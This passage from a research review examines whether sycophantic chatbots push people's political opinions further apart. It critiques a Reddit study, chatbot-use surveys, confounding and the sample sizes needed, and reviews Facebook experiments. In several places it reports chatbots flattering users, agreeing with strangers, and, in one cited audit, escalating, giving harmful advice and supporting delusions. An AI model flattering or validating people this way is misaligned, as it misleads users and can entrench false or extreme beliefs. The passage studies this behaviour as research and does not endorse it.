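Wang and colleagues also repeated the analysis with stricter cutoffs for counting someone as partisan, such as an average beyond ±0.005. This doesn't help, because a stricter cutoff selects people whose averages are further from 0. None of their tests of the main result sorts people by comments from a separate period, although their data would allow it, for example by sorting people only on comments from June to August 2021. Unless the effect survives that test, the study gives no good reason to think that ChatGPT moved the two groups further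 apart. It doesn't show that ChatGPT had no effect either, since a score this crude could easily miss a small one.

### Which comments came from a chatbot

The finding that AI-assisted replies echo the posts they answer could hold even if the main result fails, because it does not depend on the comparison year. It does depend on a detector that OpenAI published in 2019 to recognize text from much older models. The detector estimates the probability that a human wrote a comment, and Wang and colleagues label the 30% of comments with the lowest scores as AI-assisted, however many people used AI.

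The detector rated the average comment only 28.6% likely to be human, although about three quarters of the period studied came before ChatGPT existed. The researchers give one example that certainly came from ChatGPT, because its poster said so. It concerns the Republicans' struggle to elect a Speaker of the House in January 2023, and the detector rated it 13% likely to be human. More than a quarter of all comments scored below 1%, lower than this known ChatGPT example.

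Comments with the AI-assisted label are also longer on average. A long reply to a post about gas prices is more likely than a short one to repeat the words "gas prices", and the slant score would count that as agreement even if the reply disagreed with the post. Wang and colleagues compared these replies with each author's earlier average, not with replies from before ChatGPT that had the same low scores. Long replies written by people may have echoed the posts they answered before ChatGPT too.

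Another problem is that few people used ChatGPT at the time. *Characteristics of ChatGPT users from Germany* cites an early survey in which 14% of American adults had tried it. Even if ChatGPT helped to write one in twenty of the forum's comments that winter, which is a generous assumption, each of those comments would have to be 0.06 more partisan than the comment it replaced, or about 1.7 SD, to move a camp's average by 0.003. It seems unlikely that polite paragraphs from the first version of ChatGPT were that partisan.

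Most experiments on sycophancy involve a chatbot that agrees with its user, but a chatbot may also agree with someone who isn't its user. If a person pastes in a stranger's post and asks for a reply, the chatbot may write text that agrees with the stranger, who then reads it as support from another human. Audits that study one user at a time would miss this.

### The calmer tone

Wang and colleagues measured hostility by how close a comment's words are in meaning to "hate", and toxicity with a program trained on human ratings of rude comments. Hostility fell by about 0.004 in both camps, or roughly 0.03 SD. Unlike the change in slant, this fall happened in the year of ChatGPT's release, and hostility hardly changed in the comparison year. Toxicity fell by about 0.002, a weakly significant result. Wang and colleagues describe this as moving a typical comment to the 20th percentile, but the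 typical comment has a toxicity of only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1.

It is less clear whether ChatGPT caused the calmer tone. Hostility fell most among the most active authors, who showed the least sign of using AI, and it also fell in comments that the detector labeled human. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-assisted comments made the whole forum more polite. The end of an election campaign would also calm everyone, whether or not they used AI. The 2022 midterms took place three weeks before ChatGPT's release, and the comparison year had no national election. The checks with different dates covered only slant, so they don't rule out that explanation.

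Conservatives' hostility fell by 0.0058 in replies to other conservatives and by 0.0055 in replies to liberals. A fall in affective polarization, or dislike of the opposing camp, should show up mainly in replies to opponents. People seem instead to have become slightly more polite to everyone.

### Surveys of chatbot users

Reddit comments show what a self-selected group writes in public. A survey could ask a cross-section of a country's people how often they use chatbots, how extreme and certain their opinions are, and how they feel about the other party. No published survey or panel from 2025 or 2026 seems to have linked chatbot use to any of these outcomes. Existing surveys mostly measure how many people use chatbots and for what.

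About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), though Pew changed the question's wording in between. Political use is much rarer. In October 2026, another Pew survey of 5,273 adults found that 8% used chatbots for information about that year's elections (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Surveys that asked broader questions got higher figures. In May, the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 people which sources they were likely to use to learn about candidates, and 15% named chatbots, according to the newsletter caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* In a September 2025 Verasight survey, about 24% said they used large language models to inform themselves about politics at least once a week, and 53% said they never did (*Few Americans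 use large language models to get political information*).

These figures limit how large an effect a national poll could find. If chatbots made each of the 8% feel 5 points colder toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, the national average would fall by 0.4 points, which few polls could distinguish from chance.

Some studies have collected relevant data without testing whether chatbots harden opinions. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) recorded 160 ChatGPT users' feelings toward each party just before the 2026 midterms, but CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) audits the chatbot's answers and does not test whether those feelings changed. *Trust in ChatGPT for political information consumption* (Chen, Deng and Ahmed, 2026) examines how use and ideology relate to trust in the chatbot, but not how use relates to polarization.

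Research of the kind missing for chatbots exists for social media. In *The Way We Use Social Media Matters*, Matthes, Nanz and colleagues surveyed the same people twice during a national election campaign and found that only active political use, not passive use, mattered for affective polarization. Similarly, arguing a case with a chatbot might matter more than asking it when the polls close.

### How users differ to begin with

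Even a good survey would be hard to interpret, because people who use chatbots differ from people who don't. Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions*, surveyed a panel of 12,224 Americans twice over a year. Men, younger adults, people with a college education or a high income, and people in analytical jobs were more likely to use large language models. Any of these traits could be linked to different political opinions for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

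Suppose college graduates rate the other party at 25 out of 100 on average and everyone else rates it at 30. If graduates make up 70% of chatbot users and 30% of non-users, users rate the other party at 26.5 and non-users at 28.5. A survey would show that users dislike the other party more, even if chatbots had no effect on anyone.

Adjusting for education may remove an apparent difference between groups. *The Politics of AI*, a study of American workers, found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The gap became statistically insignificant after the researchers adjusted for education, and it reversed when they also adjusted for occupation and industry. Surveys rarely measure traits such as a taste for argument, which might lead someone both to hold strong opinions and to debate chatbots often.

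The influence can also run in the opposite direction, since people who are already sure of their views may go to a chatbot for supporting arguments. Surveying the same people repeatedly helps researchers see which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* did this for loneliness, following more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. On a single question about emotional isolation, more chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict later disconnection. A single survey of chatbot use and political opinion could not settle which influences the other, since even this year-long study's results depended on the questions used.

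One researcher plans to avoid these problems with an experiment that would follow 600 to 900 people for six months, described in the research proposal *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* According to the proposal, nobody has adequately tested that question over a politically meaningful period. However, the proposal is about whether people move left or right, not whether they move further apart.

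### Trends that predate chatbots

Americans' dislike of the opposing party was growing long before chatbots spread. The American National Election Studies, an academic survey, asks people to rate both parties from 0 to 100, as Kim and colleagues did in their experiment. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party grew from around 25 points in 1978 to around 45 in 2020. Almost all of the growth came from lower ratings of the other party, while ratings of people's own party stayed high.

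According to a review by the Carnegie Endowment (2023), American voters are less ideologically polarized than they think, and ordinary people's polarization is mostly emotional dislike based on identity. The review appeared less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so the research behind it describes the country before chatbots were widely used.

Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) reports another increase in affective polarization in the 2024 edition of the survey. ChatGPT was available for the last two of the four years between the editions, but this timing is not evidence that chatbots contributed. The gap had been growing by about 2 points every four years (20 points in 42 years), so some increase was likely without them. To attribute part of the rise to chatbots, researchers would have to show that the gap grew faster than it otherwise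 would have. This is difficult because a country has only one such trend, and a presidential election, inflation and new social media apps all affected it at the same time.

### Bans and updates

Researchers can sometimes get around both problems with a natural experiment, an event that changes some people's chatbots for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023 was one, since people in neighboring countries kept their access. Researchers have used it to study software developers' output, but apparently not political opinion.

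Researchers can also study a chatbot's effects by looking at what changes when it is updated. Qiu and colleagues did this with new versions of GPT but did not measure users' opinions. No study seems to have used an update to test whether chatbots harden opinions, not even the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

The closest test for politics is Zu's, which compared political messages to chatbots before and after news organizations called an election result. It measures whether users take sides more often, or become more heated or extreme, after a public event. Because the event changes the users and not the chatbot, the test can't show how chatbots affect opinion. Zu also found that among messages that took a position, extremity and heated language correlated at only 0.19 to 0.23, so users with extreme views often expressed them calmly.

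## What evidence would show that chatbots are hardening a society's opinions

Many things besides chatbots affect trends in opinion polls, so researchers need a pattern that only agreeable chatbots would produce and a study large enough to detect it. Nobody seems to have run such a study, though several teams have tried parts of one.

### The pattern that agreement would leave

Suppose everyone in the town where supporters of the car charge average 70 and opponents average 30 talks to a chatbot that takes their side. A year later, supporters might average 71 and opponents 29, which would widen the gap but leave the town's average at 50. Or the answers might stay the same while both camps grow surer of them. The table compares the shift in answers with the possible effects of two other influences.

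| Influence over a year | Supporters | Opponents | Gap | Town average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Chatbot that agrees with each user | 71 | 29 | 42 | 50 |
| Chatbot that argues for the charge with everyone | 71 | 31 | 40 | 51 |
| Partisan news, with each camp following its own | 71 | 29 | 42 | 50 |

If a chatbot argues for one side and persuades both camps equally well, it shifts the average opinion but not the gap between the camps. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested chatbots that argue for one side. On immigration, for example, every participant who talked to one heard the case for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, whatever they thought beforehand. Real chatbots can lean to one side and also agree with their users, which would change both the average and the gap.

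The average stays the same only if the camps are the same size and move equally far. If 60% of the town supports the charge, the same one-point shifts raise the average from 54 to 54.2. The growing gap between the camps is therefore better evidence of hardening than a steady average.

Partisan news can produce the same overall change in opinion as an agreeable chatbot, so researchers have to look at whose opinions hardened and on which subjects. Newspaper readers may harden on anything their paper covers, even subjects they weren't curious about. A chatbot mostly agrees about subjects its user brings up, so if it is the cause, a resident who discussed a car charge with it but never mentioned school closures should harden only on the charge.

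People with mixed views offer another way to distinguish the effects of agreeable chatbots from those of partisan news. Suppose a resident wants lower taxes and more immigration. A conservative newspaper would pull her toward the conservative line on immigration, while a chatbot that agreed with her would strengthen both opinions. Partisan news should therefore make people's opinions match their party's across more issues, and sycophancy should not. The review *Opinion Dynamics*, by Starnini and colleagues, reports that American opinions have become steadily more aligned across issues since the early 2000s, long before chatbots. This method fails if a chatbot guesses a user's politics from one subject and adapts its answers on others.

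Researchers can't subtract the effect of partisan news either, because experiments have found different effects. *Perspective-taking to Reduce Affective Polarization on Social Media* (2021) describes two of them. In one, people who followed news outlets from the other side on Facebook became less hostile to that side. In the other, people set their browser's homepage to Fox News or the left-leaning HuffPost, and their feelings toward the parties did not change significantly. A study of chatbots would therefore have to record what news its participants follow.

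The change should also be larger among heavier users. To test this, researchers would need to compare how far people's opinions moved, not where they stand, since opinionated people may be more drawn to chatbots in the first place. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, the gap between camps narrowed more among weekly AI users than among others, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Finally, after a chatbot's maker makes it less agreeable, the gap among its users should stop growing or shrink, while the trend among newspaper readers who never use it should not change.

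A study of whether chatbots harden opinions has to sort people into camps by answers they gave before its baseline. Otherwise, regression to the mean makes the camps appear to converge. This probably happened in the comparison year of the Reddit study by Wang and colleagues, making the year of ChatGPT's release look polarizing by contrast.

### How many people a study needs

A study needs more people to detect a smaller effect. The average of n people's answers varies by chance by about 1/√n SD, and the difference between two such averages varies by about √(2/n) SD. A real effect has to be about 2.8 times as large as that chance variation to have an 80% chance of passing the usual significance test. Each group therefore needs 2 × 2.8² / d² people, or about 15.7/d², where d is the effect in SD.

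| What the study compares | Effect | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Users of an agreeable and a neutral chatbot | 0.1 SD | 1,570 per group |
| People encouraged to start using a chatbot and people left alone | 0.02 SD | 39,000 per group |
| One camp's average in two successive polls | 0.01 SD | 157,000 per poll |

The second row uses the same assumed effect on each user as the first. If encouragement raises use by 20 percentage points, then among 1,000 people who get it, 200 extra people start using a chatbot and move by 0.1 SD. The other 800 behave as they would have without it. The average across all 1,000 therefore moves by only 0.02 SD, and detecting an effect one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many people.

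The third row matches the car charge example, in which one person in ten has a validating chat in a given month and moves 2 points. With an SD of 20 points, the camp's average moves by 0.01 SD. Measuring the gap between the camps instead doesn't help much. The gap grows by 0.02 SD, and detecting that takes about 78,000 people from each camp, or 157,000 in all, as many as in 30 of Pew's October 2026 surveys.

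Surveying the same people twice reduces the number of respondents needed. If their answers in the two polls correlate at 0.8, the number falls by four fifths, to about 31,000.

Waiting longer between polls would allow even smaller polls if the effects add up. If none of the monthly shift faded, a camp would move 0.12 SD in a year, and about 1,100 people per poll would be enough. If the shifts faded as quickly as they do in studies of political persuasion, each camp would be about 0.037 SD further out after eleven months, and a poll would need around 11,500 people. But a year also brings scandals, price rises and perhaps an election, which could shift opinions too.

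### Assigning people to a chatbot, or encouraging them to start

The most direct test would assign people at random to an agreeable or a neutral chatbot for several months and ask them the same political questions every few weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues have already kept people in their assigned groups for three weeks. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants were told to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

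The instructions in that trial also strongly affected what people talked about. Emotional support made up 43.1% of conversations among people told to discuss personal topics, but 9.6% among people free to choose. People rarely bring up politics unprompted, so a trial on political opinions would probably have to assign the topics, which would make the chats less like ordinary ones.

Participants would also keep using other chatbots. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 312 of 408 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories (76.5%) used another AI service more than once a month. Someone assigned the neutral chatbot might still ask Gemini about abortion. If half of all political chats happened on other chatbots, a 0.1 SD effect might be measured as 0.05 SD, and each group would need about 6,300 people instead of 1,570.

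A company could run this trial inside its own product, where people already talk to the chatbot. With a billion users, even a small share would be millions of people. OpenAI routinely gives a new model to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they use it. These tests would cover most of the trial if OpenAI also asked consenting users about their political opinions and kept each group on its assigned version for longer.

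Outside researchers can gather some of this evidence with a browser extension. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a ten-day experiment, completed by 1,256 people, in which an extension changed how often hostile partisan posts appeared in their X feeds. An extension could similarly remove validating language from a chatbot's replies before the user reads them. It would miss conversations on a phone app, and the participants on X had to agree to use only the website.

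Researchers could measure the effect of using a chatbot, compared with not using one, by encouraging non-users to start. They could pay people for passing short quizzes about what a chatbot told them. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) used quizzes in this way, and it notes that similar payments have persuaded people to watch CNN instead of Fox News and to read foreign news in China. The study also held back $5 of each prize until the participant completed the next survey, to keep people from dropping out.

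To estimate the effect on people who started using a chatbot because of the encouragement, researchers divide the difference in opinion between the two groups by the difference in use. If encouragement shifts average opinion by 0.02 standard deviations and raises use by 20 percentage points, the estimated effect on those people is 0.1 standard deviations. But people who are paid to start may use a chatbot differently from enthusiasts, and may never mention politics. People who have never used one are also becoming scarce, and those who remain are unlikely to resemble everyone else.

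Recruitment would also be a serious obstacle. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) invited 10.6 million users to join an experiment that paid people to leave Facebook, and ended up with 19,857 (*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*). At that rate, recruiting the 78,500 people needed for two groups would take about 42 million invitations.

### Waiting for a model to change

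A model update can serve as a natural experiment if some people get it before others, because researchers can survey both groups before and after the first group gets it. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users was a bad case for this, because it reached everyone within about two days and OpenAI withdrew it just as quickly.

The update also changed several things at once. OpenAI had tried to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and fresh data, and any of these might affect opinions without making the chatbot more agreeable. Two updates that changed agreeableness in opposite directions would be stronger evidence, particularly if the gap between camps widened after one and stopped widening after the other.

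The change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 might have been a more useful test. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026) tested chats about conspiracies and delusions, and found about three times as much bad behaviour (flattery, escalation, harmful advice and support for delusions) per reply from GPT-4o in ChatGPT as from GPT-5. A panel survey already running when users switched models could have measured whether they became less certain of their opinions, though the team did not test whether the models also differ in ordinary political chats.

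Outside researchers can survey people before and after a public release, but they can't make a company stagger the release. They also need the company's records to know which user had which version on a given day.

### Chat logs, audits and polls

Researchers can learn what people discussed with chatbots from their chat histories, which users can request under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people requested their ChatGPT histories, donated them and answered a survey. Repeating the survey every few months would show whether people's views hardened more on the subjects they had discussed than on others.

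People who donate their chat histories may differ from other users. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* compared 425 donors with 342 non-donors and found that both groups used ChatGPT about equally often, which is mildly reassuring. But people with angry political chats could still prefer to keep them private.

The larger difficulty is that political opinions are rare in chat logs. If 300 donors each had 500 conversations, and 27 in every 10,000 contained a political opinion, the collection would hold about 400 such conversations, spread over many subjects. A useful study would need tens of thousands of donors or a way to find the few who argue about politics.

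Researchers also can't use logs alone to separate a chatbot's influence from that of events. Zu found that after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, political messages from American users became more opinionated, more heated and more extreme, while messages from other countries did not. A researcher who followed users that month might have seen their chats and their opinions become more extreme at the same time, although the election could have caused both.

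In the audit formula, b measures how closely a chatbot's replies follow its user's politics. Researchers could estimate b every month for the main chatbots and use polls to check whether the gap in opinion between camps grows faster when b is high. Opinion in a country usually changes slowly, so a sudden jump after a chatbot update would stand out. *Opinion Dynamics* cites an analysis of the European Social Survey in which the spread of opinions varied less from year to year than between countries or topics.

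The audits would have to test chatbots the way ordinary people use them. Kirgis and colleagues ran the same test conversations on ChatGPT's website and through the API, which software developers use. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. When the team retested the same API model two months later, its behaviour had reversed, so an audit's results may be out of date within two months. Research assistants had to copy each message into the website by hand, so the study covered only 56 conversations.

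Even perfect monthly audits would give only twelve readings a year, and prices, wars and election campaigns could also shift opinions over the same period. Comparing countries or age groups that use different chatbots would help, but this design would still be the weakest for establishing a cause.

Only a company can assign different versions inside its own product, stagger a release on purpose, or link every user's version to their conversations. A new European rule might help outside researchers with some of this. Search Engine Journal reports that the EU designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on August 31, 2026, with about 159.1 million monthly users there. The designation requires yearly independent audits and data access for vetted researchers who study systemic risks. According to Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, these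 obligations start in January 2027. Even with data access, OpenAI would still choose which users get which model.

### What happened when Facebook showed people less agreement

Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on a series of studies that tried to answer a similar question about social media. Meta had no power to block the results.

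The closest parallel to a less agreeable chatbot is the experiment by Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For three months, they showed some of 23,377 consenting users less from friends, groups and pages that shared their politics, and left the other users' feeds unchanged. In the changed feeds, like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of the average feed to 36.2%, or from 143 posts a day to 92.

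The team measured eight political attitudes, including affective polarization and the extremity of people's views, and detected no change in any of them. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight.

How reassuring that is depends on what 0.12 SD is compared with. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the US has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978, so 0.12 SD is almost six years of growth. The Facebook experiment, however, could detect an effect on affective polarization of 0.019 SD, less than one year's growth. By the rule of thumb above, a study of its size should only have been able to detect an effect of about 0.037 SD. The researchers probably did better because they adjusted for participants' answers from before the experiment, which improved sensitivity about as much as nearly quadrupling the sample would have.

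Allcott and colleagues tested a stronger change by paying people $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election, and paying a control group $25 to stay off for one week. The payments cut daily use by about 83%. Affective polarization fell by about 0.03 SD on both platforms, which was not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. The researchers call this close to zero. The drop is tiny for one person, but if real, it would undo about eighteen months of the national rise in affective polarization.

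Effects of that size may well exist. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five ways of changing what people saw on social media, which reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD on average. The two most successful, which promoted more compassionate posts or added balanced news, reduced it by 0.042 and 0.044 SD. By the rule of thumb, detecting an effect of 0.027 SD takes about 21,500 people per group, while most chatbot experiments have had a few hundred.

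### Why short trials can miss effects on a society

The Facebook results did not settle the argument about social media. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue that trials on individuals can't establish what a platform does to a society and usually underestimate the effect. Some of their objections apply to chatbots more than others.

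A trial that surveys only chatbot users would miss any effect those users have on other people. In 2010, Facebook showed 61 million users a message encouraging them to vote. According to *Social influence and political mobilization*, the message directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, and another 280,000 through their friends. Counting only the direct effect would have missed more than four fifths of the additional votes. A chatbot user who becomes surer of their view on a car charge may likewise argue for it at dinner and influence the others at the table.

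People outside a trial can also affect its results. Someone whose Facebook feed no longer favors like-minded posts still sees what friends with ordinary feeds choose to share. This problem seems less serious for chatbots, because the replies a person gets don't depend on which chatbot their friends use. A trial on individuals is therefore probably a better test of a chatbot's effects than of a social network's.

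Removing a cause may also fail to undo its effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to asking long-time users of a language app to stop for a week, finding that they still speak the language, and concluding that the app teaches nothing. They point to an experiment on X in which people who switched from a chronological feed to the platform's algorithm changed their political views, while people who switched the other way did not. Making a chatbot less agreeable might therefore leave its users as sure of their opinions as before. Nyhan and colleagues raise the same possibility about their own study, which reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it because they did not want to risk harming people.

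Effects can change over time as a system and its users adapt to each other. A chatbot that remembers its user could become more agreeable over a year, and a three-week trial would not detect that.

The Facebook experiments also ran at an unusual time. *Opinion Dynamics* notes that Meta had special measures against misinformation in place during the election, so even the standard feed was somewhat different from usual.

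Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend assigning whole groups of connected people to the same condition, so that an experiment captures the effects people have on each other. An AI company could give one set of towns a more agreeable model and another set a less agreeable one. But neighbors resemble each other, so 1,000 people from one town provide less information than 1,000 people from all over the country. If just 1% of the variation in opinions lies between towns, a study that surveyed 1,000 people per town would need about 11 times as many people as one that assigned people individually. Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD would then take around 17 towns and 17,000 people per group, and more if only some residents used the chatbot.

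These criticisms explain how a null result can mislead, but they are not evidence of a hidden effect. Using them to dismiss every null result would make the hypothesis impossible to refute. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest combining methods that can go wrong in different ways, and trusting a finding more when their results agree. For chatbots, that might mean a trial lasting months, a panel survey before and after a model update, and regular audits.

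### Results that would count against the hypothesis

A convincing null result has to rule out effects large enough to matter, and a reasonable benchmark is the long-run growth in affective polarization, 0.021 SD a year. If chatbots affect only people who use them for politics, those people would have to move further to shift the national average by that much. In the Verasight survey, 24% of Americans used language models for political information every week, and they would have to move by about 0.09 SD a year. If chatbots affect only the 8% who told Pew they used them for election information, that group would have to move by about 0.26 SD a year.

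A year-long trial could compare a default chatbot, a less agreeable one and no chatbot, with participants returning to the same political questions throughout. With about 1,900 political users per group, it could detect an effect of 0.09 standard deviations. If the gap between camps, their certainty and their hostility ended up about the same in all three groups, sycophancy would be unlikely to add much to the national trend. The hypothesis could then be true only if effects that spread between people were much larger than effects on users themselves.

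If the camps moved apart equally with the default and the less agreeable chatbot, but not without one, the cause would have to be something both chatbots do other than sycophancy. If users' opinions hardened as much on subjects they had never raised with a chatbot as on those they had, the likelier cause would be the news, their friends or broader changes in society.

If a company made its chatbot clearly more agreeable for a year and the gap between its users' opinions grew no faster than among other people, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. If the company made the chatbot less agreeable and the gap stayed the same, that would be much weaker evidence against it, because people whose opinions have already hardened may not soften.
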